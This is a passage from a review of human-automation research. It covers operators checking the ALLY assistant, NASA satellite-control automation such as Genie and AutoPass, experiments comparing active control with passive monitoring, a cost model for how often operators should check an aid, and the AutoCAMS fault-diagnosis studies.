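Mitchell had not expected this result. She attributes the higher accuracy to additional checking, saying the cadets knew ALLY made mistakes with these requests and regularly checked its answers. She describes ALLY as performing as well as the human assistant on the job.

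The model of checking from the beginning of the report shows how this could happen. Suppose both assistants give a wrong answer 20% of the time. Among the answers she checks, the operator catches three-quarters of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct answers. If she checks 30% of the human assistant's answers and 80% of ALLY's, the final error rate is about 16% with the human assistant and 9% with ALLY. In a session with three requests, she would average 2.5 correct answers with the human assistant and 2.7 with ALLY. These numbers are invented, but they show that an assistant can produce better results than an equally accurate one because the operator trusts it less and so checks it more often.

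The cadets apparently judged ALLY's answers well enough for their checking to do more good than harm, despite Woods's doubts about people's ability to judge a machine's solutions. The job made ALLY's answers relatively easy to judge, because an operator who checked a refusal had to work out part of the answer herself. She had good evidence that ALLY was wrong if she found a suitable later time, and no reason to overrule it otherwise, so she would have caught many of ALLY's errors and added few of her own.

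The group also measured how long the cadets took to respond to requests, and Mitchell reports no significant difference between the assistants. A slow answer could make a contact impossible, but any delay from the additional checking was too small for the experiment to detect.

It is less clear why the cadets checked the human assistant less. They may have thought a person was less likely to make this kind of mistake. They could also ask a person whether he had considered waiting half a minute, and might have accepted his answer. ALLY could not answer such a question, so a cadet with doubts had to look at the schedules.

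### Did the cadets' styles cause the results?

The cadets chose how to use ALLY instead of being assigned a style, and the researchers identified their strategies from the questionnaires and logs. A cadet who planned for schedule conflicts may have done well because she planned, or she may have been a better operator to begin with and planned because she understood the system.

Workload could produce the same pattern. A fast operator has time to check the schedule for trouble, while a slow one is still dealing with the last failure and hands the next conflict to ALLY. In that case, performance would determine style, rather than style determining performance. Telling the slow operator to plan ahead might even worsen her performance, because she would have less time for the failures she was already struggling with.

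A researcher who looks for strategies after the event can also mistake coincidence for a pattern. Suppose five of the ten cadets have a habit that doesn't affect their performance. The chance that the three best performers all have it is one in twelve. With ten unrelated habits of this kind, the chance that all three share at least one is 58%. Mitchell writes of "some" and "several" cadets without giving numbers or individual scores, so readers can't tell from her account how closely strategy and performance were related. She presents the strategies as material for a future theory of cooperation and describes the research as exploratory.

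The evidence on checking is better in that it compares the same ten cadets with two assistants, so differences in skill between cadets cannot explain the result. Chance could explain it, and so could practice if the cadets all used ALLY last. The assistants also differed in other ways. For example, ALLY gave a reason for each refusal, which may have helped the cadets find the right answer regardless of how much they distrusted ALLY.

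A more direct test would give every operator the same version of ALLY and tell a randomly chosen half that it never considers a short delay. If those operators checked more refusals and answered more requests correctly than the rest, knowing about the weakness would probably be the cause. Bushman's experiment did not make this comparison. It is also unclear whether the cadets learned of ALLY's mistakes from their instructors or discovered them during training. This matters because if operators can discover an associate's weaknesses themselves, they need only time to practise with it; otherwise, someone has to tell them.

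### Known and hidden weaknesses

Mitchell's explanation is plausible despite these uncertainties, because people can check an assistant's work much more efficiently when they know its weaknesses. The cadets knew which of ALLY's answers to doubt. If they also understood why ALLY went wrong, they knew what sort of mistake to expect and where to look for it.

Suppose an associate does 50 jobs in a session and makes five mistakes, and the operator has time to check ten jobs. If the operator knows that all the mistakes are among the ten answers to requests, she can check those ten and find all five. If she doesn't know where the mistakes are, checking ten jobs at random takes the same effort but finds only one mistake on average.

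An operator who doesn't know of any weakness in the associate may not make even those ten checks. If it has been right every time she has looked, checking seems a waste of time, and she may gradually stop. When the associate then makes a mistake, she is likely to accept it. This would count as complacency if the stakes were high, even though nothing in her experience had warned her.

Even cadets who knew that ALLY couldn't anticipate schedule conflicts may have found this weakness easy to overlook. When ALLY wrongly refused a request, they could check its answer against the schedule. But a conflict that ALLY had failed to anticipate looked like any other, and ALLY then offered to resolve it. The cadets therefore regularly saw what ALLY could do, but nothing reminded them of what they could have done earlier.

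Designers could apply this by having an associate state the limits of each answer. ALLY could have ended a refusal with a note that it had not checked a later start. The operator would then have known to check that herself, even if she had never seen ALLY make the mistake. Such a note would help less if it appeared on every message, since people soon stop reading warnings that are always there.

Knowledge of a weakness can also become outdated. The more accurate an assistant is, the better an operator must be at judging its answers for her checks to help. If engineers corrected most of ALLY's errors and an operator kept checking its answers in the same way, checks that had improved her results might begin to worsen them.

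## Satellite-control systems that followed ALLY

The cadets who did best with ALLY had worked out for themselves which jobs to keep. During the 1990s, Christine Mitchell's group tried to design satellite-control software that would keep any operator involved, until NASA's shrinking budgets shifted the work towards unstaffed control rooms. *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations* (Mitchell, 1999) describes both the designs and the shift. The group tested the later systems with working NASA controllers instead of students, which makes the results more realistic. But the controllers chose their own working styles, as the cadets had, so the tests are better evidence about displays than about working style.

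### GT-MOCA: an assistant open to inspection

Operators could not see ALLY's blackboard, its record of what they seemed to be doing. Patricia Jones put the blackboard on the screen in her doctoral project, the Georgia Tech Mission Operations Cooperative Assistant (GT-MOCA). In *Human-computer cooperative problem solving*, Jones and Mitchell (1995) set out five principles behind GT-MOCA. The table pairs them with the features that seem to put them into practice, though most features serve more than one.

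| Principle | What it requires | Related features |
|---|---|---|
| Human in charge | The operator keeps control of decisions | Optional delegation, and advice she can switch off |
| Mutual intelligibility | Operator and program can follow each other's work | A display of the activities the program expects |
| Openness and honesty | The operator can inspect what the program is doing | Confirmation of delegated actions |
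| Management of trouble | The program helps her notice and repair mistakes | Reminders of missing, late or misordered actions |
| Multiple perspectives | She can see the situation in several ways | Activity display, message lists and graphics of the spacecraft |

In *Intelligent Resources for Satellite Ground Control Operations*, Jones gives the example of playing back a spacecraft's tape recorder. The operator sees the playback among her current activities and can do it herself, ask for a checklist or delegate it. If she asks for a checklist, GT-MOCA looks up which of the spacecraft's two recorders this contact uses and lists the commands for that one. She can ask what any command is for and how to issue it. If she delegates the playback, GT-MOCA marks it and all its steps as the program's responsibility. It marks the larger activity that includes the playback as "shared" while she is still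 responsible for some of its other parts. These labels might help an operator who has delegated many jobs notice how few she has left.

Flight analysts from two NASA missions tried GT-MOCA in a realistic simulation. Jones and Mitchell found that controllers considered it useful and that it improved performance on some parts of the job. In a later summary, Mitchell reported no significant difference between a human-computer team and the standard two-person team. Both statements can be true if the improvement was relative to working without GT-MOCA. However, she gave no figures, and the test, like the ALLY experiment, may have been too small to detect a real difference.

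GT-MOCA combined a new display with checklists, reminders and delegation, so its overall results can't show how much the visible blackboard contributed. They also don't show whether controllers became more active. One controller might have used the activity display to check the program's understanding of the situation, while another handed over whole functions and read the confirmations. The display could even encourage a passive style if an operator worked through the listed activities instead of looking at the spacecraft's data. Jones acknowledged that GT-MOCA's parts were poorly integrated and that it did not support planning, which was also ALLY's weak point.

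### A shared display or a shared assistant

Jones's next system, Intelligent Support for Activity Management (ISAM), was meant to correct both faults. It recorded each activity's priority, the resources it needed and its timing relative to other activities. It also supported two operators at once, which suited NASA's control rooms.

Jones and Jasek (1995), in *Evaluating levels of automation in cooperative supervisory control*, compared two versions. In the "mediator" version, both operators could see the blackboard on a shared display. In the "associate" version, either operator could delegate activities to ISAM while they worked. The researchers compared the teams' reaction times and errors, and analysed the operators' actions and conversation to find out how they coordinated. The design is useful, but the abstract doesn't report which measures differed, so it provides no evidence for either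 version.

The design is useful because the two versions can affect performance in different ways. A shared display can help only by changing what the operators notice, say or do. With delegation, reaction times can improve because the computer reacts quickly, even if both operators have stopped paying attention. Recording their conversation helps show whether they are still attentive, since a team that discusses ISAM's work is probably still checking it.

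Delegation within a pair also creates a risk that one operator with ALLY did not face: each person may assume that the other is checking. If each independently checks half of the assistant's outputs, together they cover 75%. If each relies on the other and checks only a fifth, they cover 36%, less than one operator alone covered in the first case.

### GT-IMaC: displays for people who mostly watch

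Most of a satellite controller's work is monitoring, and conventional displays made it tedious. *Computer Support for Cooperative Tasks in Mission Operations Centers* (Fox and Moore, 1994) describes controllers who each watched hundreds of readings on several screens during a contact, or "pass", of 10 to 20 minutes. The readings were mostly letters and numbers. Colours marked out-of-limit readings, but the controllers still had to spot them and work out what they meant for the spacecraft as a whole.

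Georgia Tech Interactive Monitoring and Control, or GT-IMaC, was a four-step method for designing better displays. The designers used the operator function model to decide what each display should show and how. In *A methodology for the design of interactive monitoring interfaces*, Thurman and Mitchell (1994) wanted an interface that engaged the operator in monitoring, so that she would detect faults efficiently and reliably.

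Eight NASA satellite operators tested an interface built in this way. Mitchell reports that they trained on both the new interface and a copy of the conventional one, then controlled a simulated system through eight scenarios of about ten minutes each. Every scenario contained eight faults, a control procedure and some record-keeping. The researchers measured how many faults the operators detected, how quickly they detected them, how long they took over procedures and how many mistakes they made.

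Mitchell reports that performance was consistently better with the new interface, but then writes that detection times were "significantly higher" and detection rates "lower", which would mean that the operators were slower and missed more faults. She almost certainly reversed the two words. Elsewhere in the report she says that the displays significantly improved performance, and Thurman (1997), in *The Interactive Monitoring and Control (IMAC) Design Methodology*, also found better performance with the new interface. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, but neither statement gives its size. The operators also made significantly fewer errors in control procedures, and all eight preferred the new interface. NASA later made many of the interface's features available to new satellite teams.

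Because the same people used both interfaces, this is good evidence that the display helped, but weaker evidence that it made them more active. Suppose an operator checks 300 readings on ten pages, spending six seconds on each page. She completes a round every minute, so a new fault waits 30 seconds on average. If a better display lets her cover the same readings in 12 seconds, the average wait falls to six seconds, although she is no more attentive than before. A display might also prompt a less diligent operator to make a round every minute instead of every two minutes, cutting the average wait from 60 seconds to 30. Both operators detect faults sooner, but only the second has changed her working style. To distinguish the two effects, researchers would need to know where the operators looked and how often.

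The scenarios also contained a fault every 75 seconds on average, enough to keep almost anyone alert. The experiment doesn't show whether the new interface would help even more during quiet passes, when operators are most likely to lose interest, or whether its effect would wear off once they got used to it.

Mitchell also writes that the new displays reduced the required staff from two people to one, but the experiment she describes compared two displays and did not compare one operator with two. In the control room for SAMPEX, a small NASA satellite that studied energetic particles, the second person also helped check commands. According to Fox and Moore, a senior analyst read each command aloud while a controller typed it. Both checked the wording, the controller sent the command while the analyst watched, and both then made sure that the spacecraft had received it. A better display might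 prevent some of the errors that this routine caught, but removing the second person also removes an independent check.

### Genie: passes with nobody present

NASA's next step was to remove both people. It wanted to cut operating costs by 70% for spacecraft that had outlived their original funding, and most of that cost was staff. SAMPEX, for example, was first funded for 18 months and was still collecting data years later. Genie, a program developed at Goddard, was supposed to run SAMPEX's passes automatically, first during the night shift and then over whole weekends. In this approach, which engineers call "lights-out" automation, the system pages an operator if something goes wrong, and the operator comes in without having followed what led up to it.

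Cooter, Davis and colleagues explain in *Alternative Approaches to Mission Control Automation at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center* that a Genie script resembled a flowchart. It laid out the decisions and actions of a pass in order, with time limits, while other checks ran in the background. Genie could both monitor the spacecraft and send it commands.

Georgia Tech researchers went to the SAMPEX control room in February 1996 and watched 19 passes on which the team could have used Genie. The same researcher attended every pass, took notes, and afterwards asked the operators to explain any problems. Computer logs recorded what Genie and the control system did. Mitchell reports that none of the 19 passes met the lights-out goal, because a person had to intervene during each one.

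NASA found this so shocking that the researchers repeated the study in June 1997, when the team had had more than another year with Genie. They watched 18 more passes and found no significant difference in the problems. Across both studies, the operators used Genie as follows:

| Use of Genie | Passes | Share of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 19 | 51% |
| Advisory only | 11 | 30% |
| Not used | 7 | 19% |

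Nineteen failures in a row are strong evidence against unattended operation on SAMPEX. If the arrangement could complete even 15% of passes unaided, and the passes were independent, the chance of 19 straight failures would be less than 5%. The evidence against the software alone is somewhat weaker, because operators sometimes decided in advance not to let Genie run the pass, and an operator who is present may step in before finding out whether the program would have recovered. Consecutive passes can also share a single unresolved fault, in which case they are not independent.

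The table contains the clearest evidence about style in the two studies. On the seven passes without Genie, the operators had rejected it because of limitations they thought it had. This is active delegation, since they decided what the program could handle before giving it the job. The researchers did not compare the results of operators who delegated more and less, so the studies don't show whether these decisions were good.

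Mitchell concluded that Genie's structure made it unreliable and brittle. The second study supports this conclusion, because another year of practice should have helped if the operators' habits had been the main problem. But she also notes that it had become common for staff to leave NASA's control rooms within twelve months. Some of the operators in the second study may therefore have been new to Genie, even though their team had used it before.

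Genie did much better on other missions. Cooter and colleagues interviewed flight teams and found that Genie had helped automate two astronomy satellites, the Gamma Ray Observatory and the Rossi X-ray Timing Explorer. Staff fell from 22 to 7 on the first and from 15 to 7 on the second. For the Gamma Ray Observatory, the developers worked beside the operators in the control room, and together they wrote the program's rules. Cooter and colleagues consider this kind of participation a key to success. Mitchell's criticism therefore seems too broad if she meant it to apply to Genie on every mission.

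The two accounts also use different standards of success. Mitchell's group counted passes that needed a person, whereas Cooter and colleagues relied on interviews and staffing figures. None of the missions Cooter's group studied had automated its response to anomalies, even routine ones, so people still had to handle them. The Rossi team kept staff in the control room for 16 hours a day because a cracked solar array meant a slow response could end the mission. With Genie handling the routine work, its controllers took over mission planning.

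### AutoPass: making failures understandable

An operator who answers a page at night has not watched the pass, so she depends on what the automation can show her about its own failure. Mitchell's group built AutoPass to do the same job as Genie in a way that operators could follow. It ran on OFMspert, the program that had interpreted operators' actions for ALLY.

For example, the last step of the SAMPEX pair's routine is to check that the spacecraft has received a command. AutoPass counts the commands sent and the commands received. If the counts differ, it starts the troubleshooting procedure that operators normally use for this problem. Mitchell argues that programs like Genie are brittle partly because they lack this flexibility. An operator should also find AutoPass's actions easier to understand, because they correspond to activities she already knows.

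In a comparison of Genie and AutoPass, eight certified SAMPEX controllers watched replays of automatically controlled passes under each system. They were told to treat the replays as recordings of unattended work from, for example, the previous weekend. When something unusual happened, the experimenter paused the replay, and the controllers described the situation and its cause, judged whether the automation was working correctly and, if it wasn't, suggested a remedy.

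Mitchell reports from the initial data that, with AutoPass, controllers were much more likely to explain what had failed, why the software had failed and how to change it. With Genie, they could do this in hardly any cases. She gives no percentages. The result is more convincing because the participants worked on SAMPEX, where Genie was in use, so any familiarity should have favoured Genie. But the researchers who ran the comparison had also designed AutoPass, and judging an explanation leaves more room for bias than timing a response.

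The procedure separates the effect of the automation's design from that of the operator's style unusually well. The experimenter paused the replay and asked questions, so every controller had to check, whichever system was running. The difference in their answers therefore can't be due to some controllers investigating and others not. AutoPass probably helped operators recognise more of the errors they checked. It may also have made them less likely to overrule correct outputs, although Mitchell doesn't report separately how often controllers mistook normal operation for a fault. The experiment doesn't show how much operators would check without prompting.

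Understanding a failure afterwards is also different from rescuing a pass with ten minutes left. Mitchell writes that AutoPass could manage a much wider range of passes without staff than Genie could, but she reports no field study of AutoPass to compare with the 37 observed passes.

The next project from Mitchell's group, Apprentice, was meant to keep operators involved in the automation. It was designed to watch experts, compare their actions with its own predictions and save the cases where they differed. Operators would later review these cases and correct the program themselves, without waiting for a software engineer. When Mitchell wrote her report in 1999, the group had not yet evaluated it. The plan depended on having skilled operators to learn from, and lights-out control would leave fewer of them. Staff who had never run a pass by hand would find it harder to recognise a bad one,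 let alone correct the program that produced it.

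## Monitoring: experiments on active and passive operators

The cadets and satellite controllers chose their own ways of working. In *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, Idaszak and Hulin (1989) instead told some operators to work actively and others passively, then compared how quickly the two groups noticed trouble.

### An assigned style

The operators were 112 male psychology students at the University of Illinois, who worked in pairs for one two-hour session. Each watched a screen showing 12 or 13 linked components, each with a number that was supposed to stay within a range. A drifting number first reached a "limit", a value still inside the range but near its edge. Unless the operator noticed this and brought the number back with the arrow keys, an alarm symbol appeared on the component.

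The normal values followed simple rules. For example, if two components fed a third, each had to have a lower value than the third. An operator who knew the rules could therefore work out for himself whether a number was right.

The researchers taught the active group to use the rules, told them to adjust components before an alarm went off, and said that this would take close attention. They told the passive group that the computer applied the rules and would raise an alarm when something deviated, so operators did not need to watch the screen constantly. A nature film played on a video recorder during the task to give bored operators something else to look at.

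After 20 minutes the operators took a quiz on the film and drew their part of the system from memory. Eight minutes into a second session, some components stopped responding to adjustments. The operators had two minutes to notice the problem before the monitoring task ended, then up to 20 minutes to trace the cause on a paper diagram of 25 components. Idaszak and Hulin also varied whether teammates talked to each other, first while monitoring and then while diagnosing.

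| Measure | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a limit (at most 10 seconds) | 6.7 s | 8.8 s |
| Time to notice an alarm (at most 20 seconds) | 3.1 s | 4.8 s |
| Score on the film quiz (out of 42) | 11.9 | 24.6 |
| Remarks about the task, in pairs told to talk | 106 | 50 |

The active operators were faster at both kinds of detection, and the film scores show that the passive operators' attention went to the film. The alarm result is more informative because both groups were supposed to respond to an alarm as soon as they saw it, whereas the passive operators were slower with limits partly because they had been allowed to wait for alarms.

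The alarm result is also less secure than the limit result. Idaszak and Hulin analysed the operators as individuals, although teammates sat side by side and half of the pairs were talking. If teammates' times were very similar, the experiment had closer to 56 independent observations than 112. In the extreme case, the test statistic for alarms would fall from 6.9 to about 3.5, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The statistic for limits would fall from 41 to about 20 and still be clearly significant.

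Several results did not favour the active group. In their drawings of the system, active operators remembered only about one more component value on average, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Talking while monitoring slowed the detection of alarms. It slowed active operators' detection of limits by about a second, although it seemed to help them make adjustments faster. The active operators also found monitoring harder work.

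The evidence on diagnosis is weaker than the report's abstract suggests. Idaszak and Hulin report no overall advantage for active operators in finding the cause of the failure. They found a marginal interaction between working style and talking while diagnosing (*p* = 0.08), based on only about 29 scored solutions. Active operators who talked gave the most plausible answers and took the longest, while passive operators who talked gave the least plausible answers. Idaszak and Hulin also do not compare how soon the two groups noticed that the system had failed, although noticing failures is a supervisor's main job.

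Because the researchers assigned the styles, the faster detection can't be explained by better operators choosing to be active. But the instructions differed in several ways. The researchers taught the active group the rules, gave them a goal and told them to watch closely, while they told the passive group that they didn't need to watch closely. A third group, told to watch closely but not taught the rules, would have shown whether understanding the system helped beyond watching it closely. The poor drawings hint that close watching accounted for most of the faster detection.

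An active style also required little sacrifice in the experiment, because an operator who ignored the film missed only entertainment. In a control room, watching one display usually takes time away from other parts of the job.

### Controlling or watching

The passive operators in this experiment still made the adjustments. Engineers had already spent years on a starker comparison, between people who control a system by hand and people who watch an autopilot do it. The early claim that people detect failures better when they are in control came from that research.

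*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes an experiment in which five student pilots followed a moving target on a small screen. In some trials they steered the cursor with a stick, and in others they watched an autopilot steer it. The researchers adjusted the autopilot's delay so that it tracked about as accurately as each student did. Occasionally the cursor suddenly became slower to respond to the controls, and the student had six seconds to pull a trigger. Some trials added a second tracking task for the other hand, at one of two levels of difficulty. Each student encountered 30 of these failures in each of the six conditions.

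The students detected failures considerably faster when they were steering, and later authors usually cite this result. But the table of raw scores shows that they also missed more failures. Without the second task, they caught about 48% of the failures while steering and 69% while watching. False alarms were similar, at about 12% and 14% of the intervals without a failure. Wickens and Kessel describe detection by hand as "only slightly less accurate", using a measure that combines hits and false alarms, but missing half of the failures instead of a third could matter a good deal in an aircraft. The average detection times also leave out the missed failures. After the first second or two, the students had caught more failures when steering, but by the end of the six seconds they had caught more when watching.

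Wickens and Kessel attributed the early lead to the feel of the controls. When the system changed, the students began to move the stick differently, often before the error on the screen was obvious, and they could tell from their own hand movements that something was wrong. This adaptation also explains the misses. The change becomes harder to notice when a person compensates well enough to keep the error small and gets used to the new movements.

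Other experiments more clearly favored either active or passive operators. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, describe a simple tracking task in which active controllers noticed a change in about one second and passive monitors took three to five times as long. A third group moved the stick while the screen, unknown to them, replayed someone else's errors. They took about 50% longer than the real controllers. People were therefore fastest when they could compare what they did with how the system responded, and moving the stick wasn't enough by itself.

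The same chapter reports the opposite result for a simulated landing. Pilots flew an instrument approach with the autopilot controlling both axes, one axis or neither, and the failure was a slow drift away from the correct path. They detected it sooner on an axis that the autopilot was flying, and the only failures they missed were on axes they were flying themselves. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored and highest when they controlled the aircraft. (A later review, Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, gives the workload result the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

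Two differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. In the tracking experiments, the system began to respond differently to the stick, so people controlling it by hand could feel the change. In the landing experiment, the aircraft handled as before but headed the wrong way, so flying by hand gave no extra clue. Landing an aircraft also takes far more attention than following a dot, which leaves less for noticing faults. William Rouse, an engineer whose 1981 work Gawron quotes, combined both points. He proposed that controlling helps if it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough capacity to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work.

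Neither explanation fits all the evidence. In the 1977 experiment, the second tracking task made detection worse in both modes, but the controllers were still faster, so extra work alone doesn't reverse the result. The kind of work also matters. In a later study that Gawron describes, mental arithmetic interfered with detection while watching, whereas additional tracking interfered with detection while steering. Kessel and Wickens also expected detection to be worse with a stick that moved freely than with one that resisted movement, but it wasn't. This is evidence against the stick's resistance being the source of the cue, although people can sense their hand's position and speed without any resistance.

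A follow-up experiment with sixteen people is more directly relevant to working style. Controlling the system by hand made people better at detecting failures when they later monitored the autopilot, but monitoring first did not improve their later manual control. This supports Bainbridge's advice to give operators regular periods of manual control, which may make them better at monitoring the rest of the time.

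### Hands on the column

van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tried the comparison with 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot met two gradual problems, a failing engine and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The pilots believed that they were judging the simulator's realism.

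Pilots took just over 20 seconds to detect the engine failure in either mode, but they noticed it in different ways. When flying by hand, most felt the aircraft roll and yaw. On autopilot, most saw the drop on an engine gauge, perhaps because they had more time to look at it. The ice produced no such gauge reading. It pushed the nose up, and either the pilot or the autopilot had to hold the nose down. Pilots noticed the ice after an average of 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall.

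The simulator's control column moved whenever the autopilot steered, so pilots could feel its corrections. Two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column during the icing flight on autopilot failed to notice the problem before the stall, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off. Keeping a light touch on the column takes very little effort, and it was associated with detecting the problem 23 seconds sooner. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may simply have been more attentive.

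Flying by hand did not guarantee detection either. Two pilots noticed the ice only at the stall, apparently because they had been pushing the nose down without thinking about it. Like the automatic valve that hides a leak, a skilled person can correct a fault so smoothly that nobody notices it, including that person. An operator can therefore control a system actively without actively checking it.

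### When a reliable aid stops people looking

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave operators an aid whose job was to detect faults, which none of the experiments above did. Forty people took part in two experiments, each in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. In the first experiment, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The operators were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

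For some people, the routine corrected either 87.5% or 56.25% of the malfunctions throughout. For the rest, it alternated between these rates every ten minutes. People with the alternating routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for people with a constant one. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people's only task was to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all the malfunctions whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

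Detection was therefore poor only when the aid was steady and people had other tasks to do. Tedium alone can't explain this, because the people who had only gauges to watch did well. Gawron summarises a related comparison of monitoring with and without an aid. With the same competing tasks, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine themselves and less than 40% when they supervised an automated monitor. Pilots did better than students but still caught less than 60%.

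Nobody told the people with the constant routine to stop looking, so an operator who starts out active can become passive, as may have happened with ALLY.

### Is it complacent to look less often?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a fault doesn't show that an operator was complacent, because she may have been looking as often as she should. An operator with three tasks has to look away from each one most of the time. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds and she looks every 30 seconds, she will miss two-thirds of the faults however alert she is when she looks, and 30 seconds may be the right interval given her other work. To show that she is complacent, a researcher needs to know how often an ideal operator would have looked.

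The same requirement applies to anyone who defends her. Saying that she divided her attention sensibly also presupposes some standard of sensible division. A simple one comes from balancing the cost of looking against the cost of finding out late. Let each look cost *k*, in lost performance on other tasks. Let faults that the aid misses arrive at a rate *m*, and let each cost *h* for every second it goes unnoticed. If the operator looks every *T* seconds, a fault waits *T*/2 on average, so the total cost per second is

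*k*/*T* + *mhT*/2

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k*/*mh*)

An operator should therefore check less often as the aid improves, but only in proportion to the square root of the improvement. If the aid misses a quarter as many faults, she should wait twice as long between checks. If each fault does four times as much harm, she should wait half as long.

The two constant routines missed 2 and 7 of every 16 malfunctions. By this standard, people with the worse routine should have looked √3.5, or nearly 1.9, times as often as people with the better one. The alternating routine missed 4.5 on average, so the ideal rate of looking for that group lies between the other two. Yet people with the alternating routine caught a far larger share of its misses than the constant groups did overall. If the constant groups were equal in size, people with the worse constant routine caught at most 66% of its misses,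 even if people with the better one caught none. The alternating group caught 82%, although it had less reason to look than the group with the worse constant routine, so average reliability doesn't justify the difference.

Checking the gauges less often could still be partly sensible. When an aid's reliability changes, each look at the gauges also helps the operator judge how good the aid currently is, which makes looking more useful than the formula assumes. The formula also needs values for *k* and *h*, and the experiment did not specify how much a missed malfunction or a tracking error counted. The low detection rate shows that the person and aid together performed badly at this task, but whether the people were at fault depends on what else they achieved with the time. A fair test would pay them for all three tasks at stated rates and record where they looked.

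The formula also applies to Idaszak and Hulin's experiment. Watching the film had no value to the task, so *k* was close to zero and the best policy was to look almost constantly, which is roughly what the active group had been told to do. If the operators had been doing real work instead of watching a film, the same instruction might have done more harm than good.

### Taking over after the aid fails

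Even an operator who notices a failure immediately still has to respond to it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this response in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions with an expert system at one of five levels of control: it gave no help, offered advice, acted with their consent, acted unless they vetoed it, or decided everything. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

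After the failure, people who had been working with full automation took longer over their first decisions than people who had been deciding for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation slowed people less. When asked about the situation during the task, people under full automation had noticed the basic facts as well as anyone else but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that these people had been taking in information passively, without working anything out from it. This explanation fits the result well, but the researchers inferred it from the answers, and the loss they found was in the speed of decisions.

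The finding implies that an operator could check every gauge on schedule, satisfy the formula above, and still be slow to take over because she had no reason to think about what the readings meant. Having to approve each decision gives her a reason. Instructions or a display like GT-IMaC's might also do so, but the experiment varied only the level of control.

Keeping people involved also lowers performance while the automation works. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a more demanding control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. Performance in normal conditions improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but this made people worse at recovering when it failed. How much to automate therefore depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a slow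 recovery does.

### Air traffic controllers

Under "free flight", once a serious proposal for air traffic control, pilots would have kept their own aircraft apart while controllers passively monitored for conflicts. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of a 2001 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, reports that controllers handled the same simulated traffic both as active controllers and as passive monitors. In heavy traffic, they took almost twice as long to detect a conflict when monitoring, whereas high workload had favoured monitors in the landing simulator. A likely reason is that controllers who only monitor have to work out where each aircraft is going, which they would already know if they were directing it.

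Working controllers have since adopted a great deal of automation while remaining in control. Lamoureux, Kramer and Dulude (2024), human-factors specialists at the Canadian air navigation company NAV CANADA, observed and interviewed eight controllers in four units for the magazine *HindSight*. Over the North Atlantic, software now works out how far apart aircraft must be and warns of problems, so controllers handle far more aircraft than before. They spend less time planning ahead of the traffic and more time confirming information shortly before they need it.

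The controllers described their monitoring as continuous activity. They scan for clusters of aircraft, altitudes that are wrong for the direction of flight, and traffic about to enter the sector. They run the cursor over the list of system messages, clear alerts before they accumulate, and confirm that automated functions have finished. They also want to know what information goes into the software so they can interpret its warnings.

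Much of this resembles what Idaszak and Hulin asked of their active group, except that the controllers have years of practice and a reason to care. But Lamoureux and colleagues did not measure performance, and the eight controllers were telling their employer's specialists how they stay in control, so they were likely to describe good habits. Moving the cursor down a list of messages also doesn't prove that a controller has read them, and the page requests that OFMspert recorded have the same limitation.

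## Troubleshooting: checking an automated fault diagnosis

An operator who notices a fault must find its cause before she can repair it. If an automated aid names a cause, she can check that diagnosis against the system's readings or order the repair immediately. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues studied this choice in a series of experiments. They determined in advance which readings a proper check required, then recorded every reading that people opened. Mitchell's account of the cadets who double-checked ALLY's weakest answers includes no comparable measure.

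### The simulated life-support system

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version in which nine malfunctions could occur, all in the oxygen supply or in the nitrogen supply that maintains cabin pressure. For example, a valve might leak, block or stick open, or a sensor might fail.

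When something failed, a red master alarm light came on and a clock started. The operator had to identify the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair took 60 seconds, during which she had to control the affected subsystem by hand. If she had chosen correctly, the light turned green. Otherwise it stayed red, and she had to keep controlling the subsystem by hand while she tried again. Throughout, she was also supposed to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and, about twice a minute, click an icon that supposedly tested the spacecraft's communication link.

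The aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), displayed a diagnosis along with the alarm. The operator could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. AutoCAMS hid each of these until the operator clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. Few real control rooms work like this, but the setup created a record of every reading the operator consulted.

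### Scoring a check

For each fault, the researchers determined which readings would settle whether the diagnosis was right. An operator's score was the share of these that she opened before ordering the repair:

checking score = necessary steps taken before the repair order / all necessary steps

The simplest faults needed two readings, and others needed three or four. The most complex needed two readings and two interventions because two faults otherwise looked alike. In each intervention, the operator changed something and watched how the system responded.

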